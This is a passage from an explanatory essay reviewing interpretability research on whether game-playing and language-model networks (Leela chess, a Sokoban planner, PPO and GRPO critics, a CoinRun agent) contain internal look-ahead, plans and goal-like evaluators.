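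The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It treats the 64 squares of the board roughly as a language model treats words. Each square has its own list of activations, and attention heads carry information from one square to another. At the end, the policy head computes two lists of numbers for each square, one for the square as a starting point (a) and one for it as a destination (b). The score for moving a piece from square i to square j is

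score(i → j) = aᵢ · bⱼ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A standard formula then turns the scores of all the legal moves into probabilities. This calculation runs once per move, so the network never gets to try a move and examine the resulting board. Any look-ahead has to happen within the 15 layers.

Engineers trained the network to match the results of an earlier version's tree search. Those results depend on what happens several moves later, so looking ahead would help the network match them. But pattern recognition alone might be enough to match many of them.

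### The squares of future moves

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for positions that pattern recognition was unlikely to solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, and kept only those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

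In one position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting both players' turns. If Leela looks ahead here, it should use information about h4 when it chooses to move the knight to g6.

They tested this by patching. For each puzzle they altered the board slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move was no longer good. They chose alterations that barely affected the smaller network's output, so that the difference would be subtle. Then they ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

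In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect. In the late layers, patching the destination of the first move did, since the policy head reads that square directly. The surprising result was in the middle layers, where patching the destination of the third move had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, the researchers measured the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55.

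One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, seems to carry this information back to the first move. It often copies information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first, which in the example means from h4 to g6. The head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 connections between squares. Setting only the connection between these two destinations to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

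Other heads each carry information between squares that are one move apart for a particular piece, such as a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue past the third move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination square. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is probably the best evidence that the network works out what a future move would do, rather than just marking its destination square as important.

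Given the destination of the first move, a probe trained on the network's activations predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe's own training doesn't fully explain the 92%.

These results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, because the researchers selected difficult puzzles with a forced solution that Leela finds. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the single connection in head 12 mattered less than the rest of the head.

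### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the destination of the fifth move had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and hardly any in others. For the seventh move, the effect was small and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so this is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Head 12 in layer 12 also carries information back from these later moves, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance.

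The look-ahead described so far follows a single line, but search also requires alternatives and a way to choose between them. Cruz therefore looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and the two moves led to separate lines. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions. When Cruz patched the third-move square of one line, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. The later moves in each line therefore seem to affect which first move the network chooses.

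This apparent comparison may only reflect the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Suppose moves A and B each have a probability of 45% and the other moves share 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and leaves every other score alone, A rises to 63%, even if nothing in the network's layers compared the two lines. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

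More recent work suggests that the network does little comparing of moves before its output. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke its computations into thousands of features, which are internal signals, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced it. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. In those confident positions, switching off a feature changed later features on the same list by 67% on average, but those on the other list by only 1.8%.

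Some of this separation is expected, because the policy head scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends. Still, the separation is consistent with the network processing each candidate move mostly separately and comparing them only in the final formula.

### Solutions that disappear

The network may not play a winning line even when it has found one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off all the layers after a given point and checked which move the policy head then chose. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. About 46% of the puzzles end in checkmate.

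The earlier tests gave similar results on these puzzles, suggesting that look-ahead still occurs in them. The destination of the third move was again unusually important in the middle layers. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues also tested the puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the solution was still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the single connection in head 12 removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting all the head's other connections did so in 9.8%.

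About 87% of the lost solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers used evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish to measure how each layer's preferred moves affected factors such as king safety. The late layers increasingly preferred safe moves. The researchers then steered layer 13 in a direction that made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than steering in random directions produced.

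Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned priors for safe play override solutions that the network has already computed by looking ahead. These priors make sense in most games but give the wrong answer in rare positions where a sacrifice wins. The training objective doesn't seem to be at fault, because when the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average.

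The evidence that late layers discard correct moves is strong, but it is less clear how often look-ahead had found those moves. The 29.9% figure is a lower bound, since the information can also travel by other routes. But in some of the remaining puzzles, the middle layers may have favoured the solution only because it was a check or a capture. Steering also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than remove an override. It may also make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices.

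Either way, a network doesn't always carry out a plan it represents. If someone read the winning line from Leela's middle layers and predicted that Leela would play it, they would be wrong in all 8,648 of these puzzles.

### Does anything score the lines?

A network could represent a line of moves without scoring it. Leela's value head is an obvious place to look for a score, because it shares its 15 layers with the policy head. Jenner and colleagues attribute the look-ahead to both the policy and the value network in the conference version of their paper.

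Sandmann and colleagues found that the value head gave the player an average winning chance of 21.6% at the start of a forgotten puzzle, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. After the solution move was played, the average rose to 75.6%. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the solution higher than the position after the network's chosen move. But the network received these two positions as separate inputs, and this comparison doesn't determine its choice within a single pass. The full program adds a tree search that evaluates resulting positions separately, and with up to 800 positions per move, it finds the right first move in 97.8% of forgotten puzzles.

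The value head's estimate of 21.6% fits the Bellman equation. When Sandmann and colleagues averaged its estimates after each possible move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, they got 23.0%. The solution accounted for 13 of those 23 percentage points, since the policy gave it a probability of about 17% and it led to a winning chance of about 76%. The estimate is low because the policy will probably not play the winning move.

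The value head outputs one score for the whole position, which doesn't show that any individual line has its own score. Two features that Lin and colleagues found near the end of the newer network don't show this either. One tends to be active when the network rates the position as very good, and the other when the rating is very bad.

The policy head scores each move separately, and these scores decide what Leela plays. They don't show that the network evaluates the positions it looks ahead to, though a goal realist could say that the scores are all the evaluation one needs. Training fitted them to a tree search, so they predict which moves the search would favor, not the result of the game. The two are closely related, since the search favored moves that led to good positions. But a network that had only learned which kinds of move a search tends to favor would also have move scores.

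An experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.75%. The researchers took the activation of the feature for squares that an enemy rook defends and copied it to h7, which no rook was defending. The move's probability fell to 9.32%, so a false signal about how the move would turn out made the network less likely to play it. The network might have lowered an estimate of how good the result would be, or the signal might just have weakened a learned pattern, such as "take an undefended pawn next to the king", without changing any estimate.

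### How to test for a score

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to alter an internal score for one line and see whether the chosen move changes. They could start with positions that have two separate lines, like those Cruz collected, and train a probe on the squares of each line to predict how well that line ends, using the value head's estimate for the final position as the target. They would then change the score for one line while checking that another probe could still read that line's moves.

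Suppose the probe reads 0.8 for line A and 0.6 for line B, and the network prefers A. If it compares the lines by these scores, the following should happen:

| Change to the scores | Chosen line | Value head's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | About 0.8 |
| A falls to 0.3 | B | Falls to about 0.6 |
| B falls to 0.3 | A | Hardly changes |
| Both fall by 0.2 | A | Falls to about 0.6 |

The last column matters because the probe might have found a signal that only promotes A's first move. Changing such a signal could switch the move from A to B, but it probably wouldn't lower the value head's estimate to B's value. The estimates in the table assume that the network strongly prefers the better line, since the value head averages over the moves the policy might play. The same direction in the activations should also work for different kinds of success, such as checkmate and winning a queen.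 Random changes of the same size should have much less effect.

None of these studies ran such a test, and Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether Leela compares lines. Even a negative result wouldn't rule out a score, since the network might keep several copies of it. So far there is good evidence that Leela looks ahead, but not that it searches. Researchers have looked more closely at how plans compete inside a network using Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

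## A Sokoban network with an internal plan and learned values

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The standard research levels have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. The game is useful for studying how plans compete because each route for a box takes up particular squares, so researchers can watch two routes form inside a network and see which one remains.

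Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, giving it neither a model of the game nor a search routine. The network is recurrent, so it keeps activations from one move to the next and can continue a plan it has already started. Its three main layers each run three times before every move. A policy head then picks the move, and a value head estimates the return.

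Later researchers trained their own copies. The copy they have studied most closely was trained with a reward of −0.1 for each step, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off again, and 10 for finishing the level, with a discount factor of 0.97. This reward favours getting the boxes onto the targets and doing so quickly, and these two preferences have very different places in the network.

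### Earlier evidence of planning

The original network solved 99% of test levels of ordinary difficulty. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about 5% when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start. Extra time shouldn't help a system that only reacts to what it currently observes. But Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone, so they didn't establish what the network was doing during those steps.

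In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used a probe on the network's internal activations to predict the direction in which it would push a box from each square. The probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walks in a loop near the start of a level, even though every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it wait six steps first, about 75% of these early loops disappeared, so most of them seem to give the network time to improve its plan.

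In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used similar probes and saw plans growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They then built levels in which a box could take a short route or a long one, and steered the network towards the long one. Steering the last layer worked in 80.6% of these levels, compared with 4.1% for random directions of the same size. The gap was much smaller in the first layer (56.2% against 31.5%).

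These results are good evidence that the network has a plan that affects its behaviour, but weaker evidence that it evaluates that plan. Bush and colleagues count a system as planning only if it evaluates its plans. To show that the network does this, they relied on examples in which it dropped a blocked route or sent a box to a different target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate score for each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

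### How the network builds a path

A year later, several of the same researchers used the network's weights as well as its activations to trace how the plan forms (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreting learned search*). The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 and classed 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. A strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square, and a row of such squares makes a path.

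Some path channels hold roughly the next ten moves and others hold later ones, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square and later push a different box down from the same square.

Paths start as short segments at the boxes and targets. The network then applies small grids of weights, called kernels, which extend each segment one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. The kernels for going straight have larger weights than the kernels for turning, so a segment usually runs straight until something stops it. Walls and targets stop it by adding negative numbers to the path channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version of the study published in 2026, describes the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" because they encode where a push takes a box.

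The same kernels can also remove a path. In one large test level, a segment growing backward from the target reaches a junction, continues straight, turns at a wall and runs into a second wall. The activation there becomes strongly negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the path, so the dead end fades. The other direction at the junction then gets stronger, and the new branch meets the segment coming from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the second wall positive, the network planned a route straight through that wall.

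They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation just after a neighbouring square's activation had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the channels for later moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for the next few moves. The second figure is probably lower because activations in those channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as competition from another direction.

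This competition selects one of two open routes. Where a box could go down or right, each direction's activation strengthens itself and suppresses the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round multiplies an activation by 1.2 and subtracts 0.4 times the other. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, they go to 0.52 and 0.36, then 0.48 and 0.22, then 0.49 and 0.08, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.41 in three rounds. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active in the network at first, but soon only one remained. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

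Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks that started from different random weights, although the suppression between directions was clear in most but not all of them. The method is therefore not specific to one training run, but it may depend on this kind of network, whose activations are laid out like the board.

### Testing the path channels

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers replaced their activations with those the network computes from the previous board alone, which removes any information carried over from earlier moves. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference could come from replacing more channels, so they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3%.

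They also edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to see whether they could change the network's next action. The last two rows of the table give the results of the earlier probes for comparison.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
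| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The results in the top two rows are unsurprising, because those channels pass the chosen move to the policy head. The figure for the box channels is more informative, because these channels hold the route itself. The agent channels did worse partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers also included moments when it was.

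Both tests concern the plan and not its evaluation, because a network that stored a route without rating it would also fail if someone erased the route and change course if someone edited it. The evidence for an evaluation comes from the experiments on walls and rival directions.

### Does the network contain a value function?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations work like a value function. Each activation belongs to a square and a direction, much as a Q-value belongs to a state and an action. Information about whether a path is good or bad spreads along it, and the network chooses the stronger path. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, because it reaches its goal by an optimization process it learned in training. The group is more cautious in its conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, which use the phrase "sort of a value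 function". FAR AI, the organisation behind both studies, also warns in *Pacing Outside the Box*, its post about the 2024 work, that the network may not behave as a utility maximizer.

The comparison with Q is loose in several ways. The network works on each box separately, so no activation scores an action given the whole board. Each layer has its own version of the plan. Activations spread in both directions along a path as its strength settles, whereas in the Bellman equation an action's score depends only on what comes after it.

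It is also unclear whether a strong activation means that a push is good or only that the network is going to make it. The path channels predict future moves very accurately, as one would expect of a stored intention. One could test this by taking a planned push and trapping a different box in a far corner. Completing the planned route would still earn 1, but the network could no longer get the bonus of 10. The activations should fall sharply if they measure return, but stay about the same if they only record what the network will do, as long as it still makes the push.

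One result from the 2024 study suggests that something in the network does check where a push leads. When the researchers tried to redirect a box, they succeeded 49.3% of the time on average, but 82.5% if they counted success in any of the three alternative directions. The attempts seemed to fail mainly when the new push would have trapped the box. But the researchers edited only one square, and they suspect that conflicting plans on the neighbouring squares may have caused the failures.

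### Short paths without a preference for short paths

In ordinary levels the network usually takes the shortest route, as its training reward would favour. This happens because each application of a kernel adds one square, so the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and the completed route then suppresses the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path activations leave out the penalty of 0.1 per step and don't capture the length of a plan, so the network doesn't favour short routes by scoring long ones lower.

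To show this, the researchers built a level with a 7-square route and a 13-square route to the same target. They started the network with both routes already represented in its activations, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with a stronger activation because its last stretch suited the kernels for going straight. When the researchers left three squares unfilled on the long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short one.

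An accurate Q function would have valued the short route more highly both times. Suppose this is the last box, and ignore any steps the player needs to walk round it. The final push gives a reward of 11 for placing the box and completing the level, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.97, the return is about 8.5 for the 7-square route and 6.5 for the 13-square route. Only about 0.45 of this difference comes from the penalty, and the rest comes from discounting. The activations therefore leave out more of the training objective than just the step penalty.

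On boards much larger than those in training, the activations fade as a path gets longer. Although this resembles discounting, the fading prevents the network from completing long routes, whereas discounting would let it complete them but rank them lower. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the activations by 1.2, the network solved a 40-by-40 level it had previously failed to solve.

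This is one artificial level, and the network would seldom reach such a starting state by itself. Still, the result fits what the weights do and distinguishes two explanations that predict the same behaviour in normal play. The preference for short routes is a by-product of how the network builds them. A goal reductionist could fairly use this as an example, since "it wants to finish quickly" summarises the behaviour well even though no path activation encodes a route's length.

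The loops at the start of levels are similar. A six-step loop reduces the reward by 0.6, a small loss if it lets the network solve a level worth 10. When the researchers trained networks that could wait for a smaller penalty than taking a step, these networks replaced many of their loops with waiting. So the penalty for time affected what the networks learned. But a probe for whether the network was in a loop did little better than guessing, which suggests that the network doesn't clearly represent that it is looping.

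The preference for getting boxes to targets has a much better claim to be a represented standard. Some channels mark where the targets are, paths extend from those squares, and a blocked path loses its activation. These states explain which route the network takes, and editing them changes the route. If someone moves a target on the board, the plan can change without retraining, much as a thermostat responds to its dial. The role of targets is harder to change. If finishing a level came to mean putting boxes beside the targets, the existing weights would still produce paths to the targets themselves.

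The network therefore has both a partly represented standard for where boxes should go and a procedure that acts as if it had a further standard about time. The same activations hold the route and determine whether the network keeps it, so neither is a score stored apart from the planner, and one couldn't remove the evaluation and leave the planner intact. The network has no "goal slot", though it fits the modest form of goal realism.

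### What the value head adds

The network also has an ordinary value function, a value head trained to predict the discounted return, including the penalty for each step. The head should therefore give about 8.5 to a position with 7 steps left and 6.5 to one with 13. Taufeeque and colleagues think the head probably gets its estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels.

The 2024 probe results fit this explanation. A probe that used the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the value head's output, depending on the layer. A probe that used only each channel's average over the board, which keeps little more than a count, still explained 95.2% to 99.5%. Probes that used one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and the researchers found no sign that they detected the values of different plans.

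If this is right, the value head evaluates a plan that the path channels have already chosen. Its output depends on the plan's length, but it doesn't pick the route, and the policy head doesn't use that output to pick the move. The value head may have helped shape the path channels during training, since the two heads share layers. But an actor and critic can rank routes differently, and here they seem to. Someone who inferred the network's goal from its value head would expect it to choose the 7-square route in the test level, but it chose the 13-square one.

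## Critics that are used in training and then removed

Deleting the Sokoban network's value head after training would not change how the network plays, because the network doesn't use the value head's output to choose moves. In many other systems, a learned evaluator shaped the policy throughout training and developers then discarded it. If a goal is an internal evaluation that affects behaviour, such a system either lost its goal when training stopped or always had it somewhere other than the evaluator.

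### How a critic changes a policy

A critic affects the actor through the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted:

A = G − V(s)

Here G is the return that followed an action in state s. The training algorithm makes that action more likely in that state if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose the token in the six-square game is on square 1 and γ is 0.9. The actor steps left or right from this square with 50% probability each and always goes right from later squares, and the critic scores square 1 at 0.6. If the token steps right, the return is 0.729, so the advantage is 0.129. If it steps left, the return is 0.5, so the advantage is −0.1. Stepping left wins a prize, but a smaller one than the critic predicted, so training makes that step less likely.

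The actor computes a score for each move, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose both scores start at 0. With a step size of 2, the update adds 2 × A × (1 − p) to the chosen move's score, where p is that move's probability, and subtracts the same amount from the other move's score. After the first game, the scores are 0.129 and −0.129, and the probability of going right is 56%. From the same starting scores, the second game would have raised it to 55%.

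The table shows how each game changes right's lead over left, with the critic and without it:

| First move | Return | Change in right's lead, V = 0.6 | Change in right's lead, no critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.729 | +0.258 | +1.458 |
| Left | 0.5 | +0.200 | −1.000 |
| Average | 0.615 | +0.229 | +0.229 |

The two games produce large updates in opposite directions without the critic, but their updates agree when it is used. The average update is the same in both columns, and would be even if the critic scored the square at 0.9 or −40. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged. A critic used only as this kind of baseline therefore makes learning less noisy, but its mistakes don't push the actor in any particular direction on average.

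Most critics also help estimate the return. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known method that trains a critic for language models, usually replaces part of the return with the critic's score for a later state, which researchers call bootstrapping. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much is replaced. At λ = 1, only rewards actually received count, but at lower values the critic's scores partly replace later rewards, so its errors affect what the actor learns. If the critic overrated square 2, every step onto square 2 would earn undeserved credit. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy, for example by giving no further credit once an action's probability has risen by 20%.

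PPO does not use its critic after training. The actor takes in an observation and outputs action probabilities, and the program picks an action from them. AlphaZero's value head outputs the same kind of number as PPO's critic and learned it from the same kind of target, but AlphaZero still uses the value head to choose moves after training. Without it, the search would have no scores for unfinished lines of play.

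### Replacing the critic with a group average

A critic for a language model is often as large as the model itself, so it roughly doubles the memory that training needs. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

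Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens in unnecessary steps of a right answer. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

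The group's average reward is an estimate of V for the prompt, but the training program calculates it and then discards it, so no network learns to predict it. A model trained this way on maths problems with checkable answers may never have had a learned evaluator attached to it.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that training without a critic still uses information about value. To update the weights, the algorithm passes numbers backwards through the network, from later words to earlier ones. In an idealised model where each choice of word is a smooth function, these numbers estimate the slope of V, meaning how much a small change in the network's state would change the expected return. Real models pick discrete words, so this holds only approximately, and more closely when the model is nearly certain of the next word. The result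 may help explain why GRPO works so well. The process doesn't give the trained model an evaluator, because the numbers exist only while the algorithm computes an update.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents.

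Critics are being used again for long tasks. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, which wastes a lot of time when attempts vary greatly in length. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the group with one attempt per task and a critic. On a benchmark of software engineering tasks, their method raised a model's score from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved GRPO. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method in training. The critic needs a lot of training before it is useful, and a follow-up, *Li²SAO* (2026), focuses on the errors of a critic that starts out uncalibrated. All this evidence comes from openly published work, and closed labs may train their models differently.

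Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better with small batches of experience, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. When they trained a language model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with the smaller batches, but all the methods finished within 0.6 points of each other with the largest batch. Developers may therefore choose whether to use a critic based on their computing budget, and the resulting models can be equally good at the task. Equal scores don't prove that the models work the same way inside, but it would be strange if having a critic during training were the only reason one model had a goal and the other didn't.

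### The coin and the wall

If the critic and the actor always learned the same standard, a researcher could save the critic and read the policy's goal from it. Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. The researchers trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

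The agent mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as skilfully as ever. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin still had some effect on its behaviour. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The researchers averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level, which worked in training because the coin was always there. They also measured how sensitive the critic's output was to each part of the image, and the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin.

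They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest scores when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An actor with the same standard should have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Three standards therefore fit the training levels equally well. The reward depended on the coin, the critic's scores depended mainly on reaching the wall, and the actor's behaviour looked like moving right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have correctly predicted that the agent would ignore the coin, but would also have predicted that it would stay at the wall, which it never did.

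Part of this mismatch arises because a value function predicts future reward. In training, one more step to the right at the end of the level earned 10 points, so the critic's high score beside the wall depends on the agent being expected to take that step. Stepping into the wall is therefore consistent with the critic. Carrying on afterwards is harder to reconcile with it, because the critic's score had fallen and turning back would have raised it. However, the critic was never trained on images from beyond the wall, so its low scores there may have been little better than guesses.

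The actor and critic ended up with clearly different standards, which is also a little surprising given how closely training connected them. Langosco and colleagues set λ to 0.95. In an episode of 35 steps, the estimate that uses only actual rewards gets a weight of 0.95³⁴, or about 17%, in the advantage of the first move. The other 83% goes to estimates that rely on the critic's scores for later states, so most of what the actor learned about early moves came from the critic. Their standards could still differ because moving right raised the critic's score on every training level, so the actor could earn positive advantages without representing the wall.

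### Where a standard could remain

The CoinRun critic doesn't tell us what standard the actor has, if it has one. There are four places to look, and realists and reductionists would describe each of them differently:

| Possible location | Realist reading | Reductionist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that the actor shared with the critic | The actor uses value features that the critic's training put there | The features are left over from training, and the actor may ignore them |
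| The action probabilities | The policy ranks actions by how good they are | The ranking is just the behaviour, written as numbers |
| A representation that the policy formed for itself | The policy has its own evaluator | The policy has a forecast, which may not affect what it does |
| Nowhere separate | This policy has habits and no goal | This is the normal case, and "goal" only summarises the habits |

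In CoinRun, the actor and the critic were small final parts on one large shared network. Deleting the critic removes only its final part, so the features it used are still in the network. But sharing the network didn't give the actor the critic's standard, since the two parts evidently used those features differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they might do so because an actor needs features that help to choose actions, while a critic needs features that help to predict returns.

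Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with an assembly line where an agent accepts good parts and rejects faulty ones. The actor only has to represent whether the current part is faulty, while the critic also has to represent the parts still to come. If each correct decision earns a reward of 1 and the agent always decides correctly, the value at a faulty part is 10 when nine more parts follow and 3 when two more follow, though the right action in both cases is to reject the part.

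An actor doesn't need to share layers with a critic to carry information about value. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, and measured how much the agents' layers revealed about future return. When the actor had its own layers, they contained 37% more of this information than layers shared with a critic. The actor might carry this information only because situations that call for different actions also tend to have different values, and the measurement doesn't show whether the actor uses it.

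A separate critic can still influence the actor. Garcin and colleagues also found that such a critic tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's predictions easier to learn, which changes the situations the agent visits and learns from. Any trace this leaves would be spread across the whole policy, where it would be hard to recognise as a standard.

Many language models are trained with an actor and a critic that share no layers. Hou and colleagues, for example, started the two as copies of the same model and then trained them as separate networks, so deleting the critic removes all the weight updates made to it after that point.

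### Standards in the action probabilities

Every policy outputs probabilities, and anyone can rewrite them as scores, as with the urn. The realist has a better case when a real reward produced the numbers. If a language model has reached the best policy under a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, one can turn round the formula from the hospital example to recover the rewards:

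r = β log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

If β is 0.1 and training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the first answer's reward must have been 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, higher than the second's. Unlike scores invented for an urn, these scores can be wrong about a prompt that was not in training.

But the calculation needs both the original model and the new one, and the original isn't running when people use the new one. The new model's probabilities combine what people tend to write with what earned reward, and the two can't be separated using those probabilities alone. A phrase might have a probability of 90% because it earned high reward or because it is common in English. I think the reductionist reading is better. Outsiders can recover the reward's effect on the probabilities, but the model itself contains no separate standard for judging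 text.

### Values in the actor's own hidden states

A policy could also have formed its own evaluation in its middle layers. Choi and colleagues found some evidence for this while looking for a critic that needs less compute. Their method, POISE, fits a simple linear probe to the hidden states of the model being trained. The probe predicts the average reward that the model earns on a prompt. Its inputs are activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, plus a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word it wrote.

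The probe did about as well as a separate critic as large as the model, and often better, on tasks including maths, coding and instruction following. It worked on several models, including one with 120 billion parameters. Its accuracy held steady as training changed the policy. When Choi and colleagues used the probe's predictions as the baseline in training, a model averaged 50.1% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a full critic and 25.8% before training.

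The probe's input came from the model's reasoning, so its prediction could partly reflect how well a particular answer was going. If it predicted a high reward for a good answer, subtracting that prediction would cancel the credit the answer deserved. To avoid this, the researchers sampled two answers to each prompt and used the hidden states from one to set the baseline for the other. When they used each answer's own hidden states to set its baseline, the score dropped to 40.7%.

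This is encouraging for a realist because the actor already contains the information a critic would have learned, in a form simple enough for a linear probe to read, even when training uses no critic. Later work on "value neurons" and a "value axis" looks for similar signals more directly.

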